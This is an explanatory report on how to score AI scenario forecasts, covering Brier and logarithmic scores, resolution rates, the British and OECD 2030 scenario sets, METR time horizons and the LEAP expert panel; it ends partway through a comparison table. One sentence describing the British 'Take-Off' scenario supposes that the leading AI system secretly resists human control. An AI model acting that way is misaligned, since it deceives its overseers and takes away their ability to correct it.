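# Scoring the Track Record of AI Scenario Forecasts

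## What it takes to score a scenario forecast

A scenario forecast describes how the future may go, to help planners, officials or ordinary readers think about it in advance. Governments, research institutes and individual writers now publish such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), often looking ahead to a year such as 2030, and some attach probabilities. Other commentators make shorter predictions, such as that a machine will achieve a particular feat by a given date, or that funding and enthusiasm will fall sharply in an "AI winter". Whether readers can later tell who was right depends largely on how the author wrote the forecast.

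Scenarios long predate the current interest in AI. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1973 Rand Corporation report on political and military games in which a manager confronted two teams with invented situations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has issued emissions scenarios since 1992, and the oil company Shell produces them for energy supply and demand. In this tradition, a scenario shows what would happen if a set of plausible assumptions held.

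The methods for scoring forecasts came from meteorology. Brier (1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* while working at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters there stated the chance of rain every few hours and soon learned whether it had rained. Applying these methods to scenarios is awkward because planners seldom wrote their scenarios to be scored.

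### Scenario sets, storylines and forecasting questions

A scenario set is several alternative descriptions of the future published together, such as slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is one such set. A storyline is a detailed, chronological account of one possible future, such as *AI 2027* (2025).

A forecasting question is much narrower than a scenario. It covers one event or one quantity, and its author states in advance how the answer will be judged. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) cites an example from Manifold Markets, a platform where people bet on such questions. Users there have been betting since May 2023 on whether AI will win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The question has an event, a threshold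 and a date, but somebody still has to decide whether an unofficial entry counts.

The resolver is the person, panel or data source that decides how a forecast turned out. Resolving a forecast means judging it true or false, or giving it a value, under rules stated in advance. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, administrators do this, except for a few important questions where the rules name an individual or a small council. Sometimes the resolver annuls a question, which means cancelling it without a verdict because it was flawed or its condition never came about. For example, the question "If Congress licenses AI developers in 2026, will investment fall in 2027?" would be annulled if Congress passed no such law. Metaculus separately labels a question "Ambiguous" when its wording was fine but the facts remained unclear. Neither annulled nor ambiguous questions receive a clear verdict,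 which is a judgement of true or false with no partial credit.

Most sentences in a storyline fall well short of a forecasting question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proto-question" for the intermediate stage, where the general thrust is clear but the wording is too loose for an objective verdict. The paper's system used AI agents to draft 14,073 proto-questions from news articles and company forecasts, rewrote each with precise criteria, and had other agents check the results. Only 1,499 passed, about one in nine. The filters also removed duplicates and dull questions, so vagueness does not explain all of the loss, but the ratio gives some idea of the work needed to turn a plausible sentence about the future into one that a stranger could grade.

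A storyline that makes ten independent claims, each 90% likely, has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. A reader who asks whether the whole storyline came true will therefore usually have to answer no, however good the author's judgement. Grading each claim separately is fairer, but it gives the grader a good deal of power to decide which sentences count as claims and how to word them.

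### Exclusive and exhaustive outcomes

Scenarios are mutually exclusive when at most one of them can come true, and exhaustive when at least one must. "Rain" and "no rain" satisfy both conditions. Brier required the classes in a forecast to meet both, since only then must their probabilities add up to 100%. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) also assumes that exactly one option is correct.

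Few scenario sets meet that standard. AI progress can be slow in robotics and rapid in mathematics, so that two scenarios each come partly true. It can also take a course that no scenario describes. Wheatcroft and colleagues give the example of energy scenarios that each specify a path for the price of electricity. The real price will almost certainly not follow any of the paths exactly, so a probability attached to any one of them means very little. They call the probabilities "ill-defined" where the scenarios leave gaps, and suggest giving some of the probability to an extra scenario, "something else".

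Another fix is to define the scenarios by levels of something measurable. For example, one could measure the length of the longest software tasks that the best AI system completes half the time at the end of 2030. Progress could be called slow if that length is up to 100 hours, moderate if it is between 100 and 1,000 hours, and rapid above that. Every possible result then falls in exactly one band, but the bands leave out jobs, safety and geopolitics, which readers of scenarios tend to care about. A publisher can also keep the detailed descriptions and appoint a panel to choose the one that fits best. This guarantees a single answer, but people are then forecasting the panel's opinion.

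Many scenario planners would rather not use probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes a dispute between those who think managers should treat all scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each, and those who accept probabilities as long as they are Bayesian, meaning that they express a degree of belief. *The siren call of probability* (Derbyshire, 2017) also reports a split, with some planners rejecting probability and others insisting that scenarios are meaningless without it.

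The planners' case is reasonable if the purpose is to test a policy against several futures, but it leaves a later grader with no probabilities to score. Calling scenarios "equally plausible", as a manager at Britain's National Grid did with its energy scenarios in 2014, doesn't solve this problem. With four scenarios, the phrase might mean 25% each, or 5% each with an 80% chance of some future that nobody described.

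### The Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration

The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. For a set of scenarios numbered *j* = 1, 2, …, *r*, it is

**B = Σⱼ (pⱼ − oⱼ)²**

where *pⱼ* is the probability given to scenario *j*, and *oⱼ* is 1 if that scenario came true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 100% to the right scenario scores 0, and one who gave 100% to a wrong scenario scores 2. For several forecasts one takes the average. Brier's paper works through ten rain forecasts that average 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and someone who had simply said "30%" each time would have scored 0.42.

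Forecasting platforms and studies of AI forecasters mostly use a shorter formula for yes-or-no questions, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability of "yes" and *y* is 1 or 0. It gives half the score of the full formula, which counts the same error once for "yes" and once for "no". Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 under the short formula and 0.5 under the full one. Anyone comparing a scenario set with a platform has to check which formula each grader used. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) also halves the three-outcome score, and flips its sign so that higher is better.

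Raw Brier scores are also hard to compare across sets of questions. A forecast that gives equal probability to each of *r* options, the natural baseline, scores 1 − 1/*r*, which is 0.667 for three scenarios and 0.8 for five. A score of 0.7 is therefore worse than chance with three scenarios and better than chance with five. Paleka and colleagues make a related point about yes-or-no questions. On events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who knows only that rate has an expected score of 0.0475 under the short formula, which would be an excellent score on a set of coin flips.

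The logarithmic score is simpler:

**L = ln(p₍c₎)**

Here *p₍c₎* is the probability given to the outcome that actually happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. The best possible score is 0 and all others are negative. Giving 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of moving from 99% to 99.9%, which gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong.

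With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic and Brier scores can rank forecasters differently. MacKay imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster had given 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, while a second had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second gets the better logarithmic score because they put more probability on the actual result. The first gets the better Brier score, 0.38 to 0.405 when summed over all outcomes (lower is better), because the Brier score also penalises the second for putting all the remaining probability on the draw. MacKay finds it odd to score people on results that did not occur. Doing so has some merit for AI scenarios, since a forecaster who leaned towards the neighbouring scenario and one who spread the rest evenly held different views of the future. However, the Brier formula takes no account of which scenarios are neighbours, so when progress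 turns out slow, it treats probability on "moderate" and probability on "rapid" equally.

Both scores are proper, meaning forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the score were just the probability given to the correct answer, someone asked whether a fair die will land on six would score better on average by saying 5% than by saying the true 17%.

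Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of about 70%, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, but a scenario set supplies only one outcome. If that outcome is judged "moderate", the result cannot show whether 50% was the right probability for it. Bosse and colleagues point out that even telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes a long run of questions.

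A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom becomes pope, looks worse on calibration but has made a far more informative forecast.

### When the future is a mixture

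All of these formulas need a value for each *oⱼ*, and with scenarios that value is often in dispute. Suppose a forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and on the resolution date the world looks like a mixture of slow and moderate. If the grader calls it moderate, the score is 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375. If the grader calls it slow, the score is 0.75² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.875.

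A grader who doesn't want to choose between the two verdicts can compromise by averaging their scores or by setting the outcome to half slow and half moderate. The table shows the results for this forecaster, for one who gave each scenario a third, and for one who badly overestimated the pace and gave 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Grader's rule | 25 / 50 / 25 | Equal thirds | 10 / 30 / 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
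| Call it moderate | 0.375 | 0.667 | 0.86 |
| Call it slow | 0.875 | 0.667 | 1.26 |
| Average the two verdicts | 0.625 | 0.667 | 1.06 |
| Half credit to each | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.56 |

If the verdict is "moderate", replacing the sensible forecast with the bad one worsens the score by 0.485. Keeping the sensible forecast but changing the verdict to "slow" worsens it by 0.5. The grader's rule for choosing a verdict affects the score slightly more than the forecast does, and in this case it also determines whether the forecaster beat chance.

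For a half-and-half mixture, the averaged score always exceeds the half-credit score by exactly 0.5, so both compromises rank forecasters in the same order. They need different benchmarks, however. Equal thirds score 0.667 on any clean outcome, and comparing a half-credit score of 0.125 with that figure makes the forecaster look much better than they are. The half-credit score for equal thirds is 0.167, so the forecaster's advantage is only 0.042. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because averaging the verdicts and splitting the credit give the same number, which is −1.04 for this forecaster and −1.10 for equal thirds.

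The rule also changes what an honest forecaster should report. Under half credit, a forecaster certain that the world will end up midway between slow and moderate should report 50% for each. If a panel will instead pick a single scenario, the same forecaster should report how likely the panel is to pick each one. Forecasters who don't know the rule can't know which forecast to give, and a grader who chooses the rule afterwards can raise or lower their scores almost at will.

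### Five audit questions

Five questions, put to each set of forecasts in turn, bring these difficulties into the open.

1. **Are the outcomes exclusive?** Two scenarios that can both be partly true fail. A yes-or-no claim passes.
2. **Are they exhaustive?** A set passes if its boundaries leave no gaps, if it includes "something else", or if its rules oblige the resolver to pick the closest match.
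3. **Did the author fix the date and the resolver in advance?** "By 2030" is weaker than it looks, since it may mean the start of the year or the end. A resolver who volunteers afterwards does not count, though the grading may still be worth reading.
4. **Does the forecast carry probabilities?** Without them a grader can count hits and misses but cannot compute a Brier score. Words such as "likely" do not pass.
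5. **What share has a clear verdict so far?** This share is the resolution rate: of the forecasts whose date has passed, the proportion that a resolver judged plainly true or plainly false.

The answer to the last of these depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose an author published twenty predictions in 2023, eight due by the end of 2025 and twelve by the end of 2030. Of the eight, a resolver judged six clearly true or false, called one half right and annulled one. The resolution rate is six out of eight, or 75%. Dividing by all twenty lowers it to 30%, mostly because twelve of them are not yet due. Leaving out the half-right and annulled predictions raises it to 100%, which hides the unclear predictions the audit is meant to find. Keeping annulled forecasts in the denominator is slightly harsh on conditional predictions, which can lapse even when well worded, but leaving them out would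 reward vagueness.

If a scenario set's only date is 2030, its rate is zero out of zero, which is undefined, not 0%.

Counting verdicts reached before a forecast's deadline can inflate the author's hit rate. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026 but generally cannot prove false until the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can only resolve "yes" before then. Suppose three of the author's six clear verdicts were "true", a hit rate of 50%. If three of the twelve events due by 2030 have already occurred, adding them raises the rate to 67% without any change in the author's skill. Paleka and colleagues found the same selection effect in a published test set for AI forecasters, where at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, so their presence in the set revealed the answer. The remedy is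 to leave such forecasts out of the tally until their date passes, and to report early successes separately if at all.

A lenient resolver can inflate the resolution rate even when the denominator is clear. All 1,499 questions from Bosse and colleagues had dates between 15 October and 31 December 2025, and the team resolved them in the second half of January 2026, so the denominator was the same whether it counted all forecasts or only those whose date had passed. Their automatic resolver gave a clear verdict on 1,494, or 99.7%. A human expert then checked a random 100 and concluded that three should have had no verdict, but the resolver had given a verdict on two of those three. In all three cases, the question's data source had not published the figure.

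## The British and OECD scenario sets for 2030

Two public bodies have published scenario sets on how AI might develop by 2030. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers and officials, wrote one in 2023 and replaced it in June 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own in February 2026. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published another in 2025. The British and OECD sets include no probabilities, and parts of both are already out of date.

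### How GO-Science built its two sets

GO-Science wrote the first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and published it in April 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) rests on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how well countries cooperate. The team defined two plausible extremes for each, giving 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and discarded the inconsistent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

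Because the experts voted for variety, a scenario's inclusion in the final five is almost no evidence of how likely it is. The team also left out largely benign futures because it wanted officials to have problems to solve, so the five do not cover the full range of possible outcomes.

For the June 2026 set, the Government Office for Science kept the method but separated job losses from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations of scores, and the scenarios use five of them.

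| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Access | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 set** | | | | | | |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | – | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | – | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | – | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| **2026 set** | | | | | | |
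| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, a market correction, cautious employers and public opposition also keep AI's effects small. In Open Frontier, open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) nearly catch up with the leading companies' own models, and criminals and hostile states use them heavily. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI does most of what a remote worker does. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth and climbs to recession levels in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

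The Office says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, that the real future will combine elements of them, and that estimating their likelihood is out of scope. They also do not cover every possibility. Even the lowest capability score, 1, means systems "substantially more capable than those available today", so no scenario covers a standstill in capabilities, and none has a capability score of 2 or 4.

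A grader could still try to score the set by choosing the scenario closest to the world of 2030, but two very different scenarios can tie. If a panel scored that world 3 on everything, it would be equally far from Open Frontier, a future of slowing progress and rampant cybercrime, and Augmented Growth, an economic boom with strong international standards. The distance to each is 6 if the differences are added up and 10 if they are squared first.

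Both British sets also leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against them. GO-Science conceded in the first report that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. Read strictly, every scenario depends on a condition that will not be met, so a careful resolver would annul all ten.

### Which of the 2023 scenarios have events overtaken?

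The 2023 set has no designated resolver, so any verdict on it is informal. The scenario most clearly contradicted so far is AI Disappoints, in which AI improves only somewhat on the early 2020s and investors look elsewhere. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users went from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. Investors could still pull back before 2030, but AI developers are unlikely to lose the abilities they have already built, so at most the half of the scenario about investors can still come true.

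Two other scenarios have a mixed record so far. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" is about capable narrow systems, whereas the Office's 2026 account is mostly about general-purpose models that plan and carry out long tasks. The scenario's forecast of automation and public backlash remains unresolved. In the "Wild West" scenario, many different groups, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems. China has since become the leader in open-weight models, which is consistent with the scenario, but systems now look more capable than it described.

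Events have not overtaken the two scenarios with a capability score of 5. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge describes a system so general that nobody can evaluate it for every use, and evaluators do now report that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The scenario also scores access at 1, meaning that a few firms control the technology, but the spread of open-weight models counts against this. Judged informally, the fast scenarios have on the whole held up better than the slow ones. This is not evidence about the authors' judgement, since they never said which scenario they expected.

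The Office said it rewrote the scenarios because capabilities, investment and adoption had grown and geopolitics had shifted. A capability score of 1, the bottom of the scale, meant modest improvement in the 2023 set but now means AI that writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. Replacing scenarios four years before the date they describe is sensible planning, but it leaves a grader with two versions. It is fairest to judge each as published, because otherwise the Office could avoid being marked wrong by revising its scenarios whenever conditions changed.

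### The OECD's four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios for mid-2030, based on evidence up to October 2025. In Progress Stalls, the best systems closely resemble those of 2025. In Progress Slows, they handle well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. In Progress Continues, they complete many professional tasks that take about a month, and in Progress Accelerates, they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work.

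The paper rates each scenario on nine of the OECD's indicators, where 5 is roughly human level, and also estimates the length of tasks that AI can succeed at 50% of the time.

| Indicator | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
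| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Length of software tasks | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over 1 month |

This set is much easier to check than the British one because the OECD already has a method for rating AI on these indicators. The Stalls column repeats the OECD's ratings for late 2024. If the OECD rated AI again in 2030, the new ratings would provide most of what is needed to score the scenarios.

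The boundaries between the scenarios are the weak point. No two scenarios have identical indicator scores, so they are mutually exclusive if a grader requires an exact match, but then almost any real outcome will match none of them. The paper also offers eight variants, two per scenario. "Simple AI Agents", a variant of Stalls, differs from it by one point on one indicator, while Slows differs from Stalls by one point on four. An outcome two points above Stalls could be graded as either Stalls or Slows. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios do not cover every possibility, such as rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

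They assign no probabilities because they consider the future too uncertain. They report that the experts they consulted expected performance in line with Slows or Continues but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. This is close to a forecast but has no numbers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, by contrast, asks its members to divide 100% among three scenarios.

### What a time horizon measures

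The software figures depend on a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR hires skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

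The number measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system takes to do it. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's even chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average across those tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares a system's performance with that of a new hire or freelancer who has little knowledge of the project.

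The tasks used in the original calculation have since become too short to measure the most capable models. Most took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

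### Testing the OECD's software figures

Hobbs and colleagues started from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In the Stalls scenario, the horizon doubles once and then stops growing. In Continues, it keeps doubling every seven months. In Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Accelerates, each takes 10% less time.

The paper measures human work in 24-hour days, and it sets a month at 43,830 minutes, or about 30 such days. For science questions, the starting figure is 741 minutes. This doubles to 24.7 hours under Stalls, which the table lists as one day. The "2 days" under Slows therefore means at least 48 hours of human work, and the same calculation gives about 58. A reader who assumes eight-hour working days would take it as 16 hours. The "24 days" under Continues is 585 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time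 work.

| Software time horizon | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stalls, mid-2030 | 4.6 |
| Figure the British report gives for February 2026 | 12 |
| Slows, misread as eight-hour days | 16 |
| METR's highest figure, November 2026 | 27 |
| Slows, mid-2030 | about 58 |
| Continues, mid-2030 | 585 |

Models had passed the Stalls figure by the month the OECD published it. They have not passed the Slows figure, though a reader who misread the units would think they had.

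The comparison also mixes two task suites, since the 137 minutes comes from the old one and the 27 hours from the new one. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples in time horizon do not represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. He recommends checking diagnostic plots alongside the headline number, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

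The human timings are uncertain as well. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Models would still have passed the Stalls figure anywhere in that range, but the range includes the Slows figure of 58 hours, so whether they have passed that one is less certain than the table suggests. The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

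So far, progress on this measure is ahead of all four scenarios. Even the Accelerates rule gives a horizon of about 12 hours for November 2026, which is less than half of METR's reported estimate and equal to the bottom of its error range. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would still pass the Slows figure in mid-2027 and the Continues figure in mid-2029.

In the British report, the Government Office for Science labels its three capability trajectories as a slowdown, a continuation and a take-off relative to "current trends", but it gives two versions of the trend. It says in one place that task lengths are doubling about every seven months, while its figures of 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026 imply a doubling every three months. A panel deciding in 2030 whether progress had "continued" would first have to choose between the two rates. The lowest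 trajectory has AI completing software tasks that take an expert days, and 27 hours is already more than three working days.

### Does passing one figure rule a scenario out?

There is a reasonable case for dropping the Stalls scenario, because the summary describes progress levelling off soon after 2025, and that did not happen. This is better evidence than the 4-hour figure, which Hobbs and colleagues call indicative and describe as one input among many.

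The case against is that software is only one of seven kinds of task in the paper, and an unusually favourable one, because success is easy to check automatically and that makes it easier to train for. METR's November update also included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Both Stalls and Slows describe AI as relying on people for direction and review.

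Another problem is that "Stalls" describes the speed of progress, while the scenario's 4-hour figure is a level of capability. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the software horizon in 2030 would be 27 hours, which is proportionally closer to the figure for Slows than to the one for Stalls. Judged by the figures, a complete halt in progress would therefore count as Slows.

A one-sentence criterion such as "Stalls is false if METR's highest published 50% horizon exceeds 10 hours on 30 June 2030" could have prevented most of this ambiguity. It would still need to cover changes to the task suite and corrections, since in March 2026 METR fixed a mistake that had affected its earlier measurements. Stalls is very probably wrong about software, but its claims about robotics are unresolved, and there is no rule for combining the two into a clear verdict.

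| Audit question | British, 2023 | British, 2026 | OECD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | No | No | Only on an exact match |
| Exhaustive? | No | No | No |
| Date and resolver fixed? | 2030, no resolver | 2030, no resolver | Mid-2030, no resolver |
| Probabilities? | None | None | None |
| Resolution rate | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

### Are scenarios predictions?

The planners reply that they never set out to predict anything. The Government Office for Science presents its scenarios as tools for stress-testing, in which officials ask how a policy would perform in each future and where it would fail. It argues that probabilities can be calculated for risk but not for deep uncertainty. The argument has merit, because a bank can learn a lot from testing itself against a recession that never comes, and a ministry can learn from testing a retraining scheme against the Transformation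 Economy scenario, but a Brier score would not measure that benefit.

In 2026 RAND, the American research organisation, advised using forecasts to structure scenarios. On this view, a probability helps planners decide which scenarios to write and where to draw the lines between them. The advice seems right, if incomplete, and it would have helped here. For example, a forecast of software time horizons might have shown the OECD that its lowest figure would be out of date by publication.

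Still, a scenario set can contain predictions, some of them outside the scenarios. The Office's first key finding is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase", and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030. The Office asks readers not to interpret the cross-cutting findings as predictions, but the first of them is an unconditional statement about the future that will turn out true or false.

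Other predictions come from what the scenarios have in common. In all five, AI outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity by 2030. The Office does not claim to cover every possibility, so this is not a firm forecast. But a department that tests a policy against all five scenarios will not test it against a world where AI has yet to outperform experts in these fields.

Many of the remaining claims are conditional. In Transformation Economy, AI replaces a large share of office workers and only half of them find new jobs. Economists could check the claim about new jobs only if AI does replace those workers. The Office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, but admits that this may not hold.

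The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set for its own planning and took high AI capability as its baseline. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two in which progress slows. That choice may well be a good one, but it is a judgement about how AI will develop, and without a stated probability nobody can later check how confident the department was.

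The Office suggests that policy teams ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. If it had published its own answers in June 2026, with a figure, a date and a data source for each scenario, officials could still have run the same stress tests, and a grader would be able to score the scenarios in 2030.

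## The three progress scenarios of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike the British and OECD scenarios, the three scenarios of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) come with a resolver and numerical forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get accurate predictions from people, launched the panel in June 2025. It sends members five or six questions about once a month and pays experts $2,000 for a full year of answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of the first three surveys that November.

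### The panel and its question

The Institute sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Of the 339 who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

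The experts who answered may not represent everyone invited. About 28% of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Another difference was that 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. The team reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed.

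In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI costs no more than a human professional did in 2025 and is about as reliable.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
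| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Rapid but incremental advances | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Cars go anywhere a human driver can | 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home at human speed | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

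The Institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, experts expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The public expected 26% to choose rapid. The middle half of experts gave answers between 10% and 30% for rapid.

Murphy and colleagues at first reported these answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario. In an announcement on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, the Institute reported a 23% chance of the rapid scenario itself, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer, without mentioning that experts had only chosen the closest scenario.

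Two writers on the forum objected. Yarrow Bouchard argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the slowest scenario includes large advances, and later added that the published figures were not probabilities. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous titotal then fully explained the confusion between vote shares and probabilities.

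### How slow is the slow scenario?

Bouchard considered the slow scenario close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and put the chance of that much progress by 2030 well below 0.1%. Her main example was household robots. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism expected one around 2035. She also worried about anchoring, because respondents who see large advances labelled "slow" may take them as the minimum and raise all their answers.

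Wording can change forecasts a great deal. In 2023 the Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when it asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds of one in some number and offered comparisons such as being struck by lightning.

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, since slow would still be the closest of the three. He added that more scenarios would improve coverage but lengthen the survey, and tired respondents give worse answers. Other LEAP questions leave room for very small effects, and some respondents had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

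Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, added that experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most evidently did not find it far-fetched as a minimum. Bouchard answered that a defender could explain away any result in this way. If 95% had chosen slow, the defender would say respondents had seen through the wording. She was right that only a test comparing two versions could settle it.

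Events since then have weakened her claim that the slow scenario is wildly ambitious, at least for software. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours, more than three times the length of the scenario's eight-hour freelance jobs. Those jobs are messier than METR's tasks, but AI has to handle only about half of them. It is more doubtful that robots will reach the slow scenario. A panelist may well find in 2030 that software has passed the moderate scenario while robots have fallen short of the slow one. The instructions let each panelist decide how much weight to give each.

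Like the British set of 2026, LEAP has no scenario in which AI makes no progress. Under the "best matching" rule, panelists would vote "slow" for such a world, but they would also vote "slow" for a world with robots that load dishwashers, so readers could not tell from the result which had happened.

### Why a vote share is not a probability

Suppose Anna and Ben both answer that 23% of panelists will choose rapid. Anna thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so dramatic that every panelist chooses rapid, and a 77% chance that none do. Her answer is the average, 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%. Ben is sure that AI will end up a little beyond the moderate scenario and that exactly 23% of panelists will choose rapid.

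| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the survey question | 23% | 23% |
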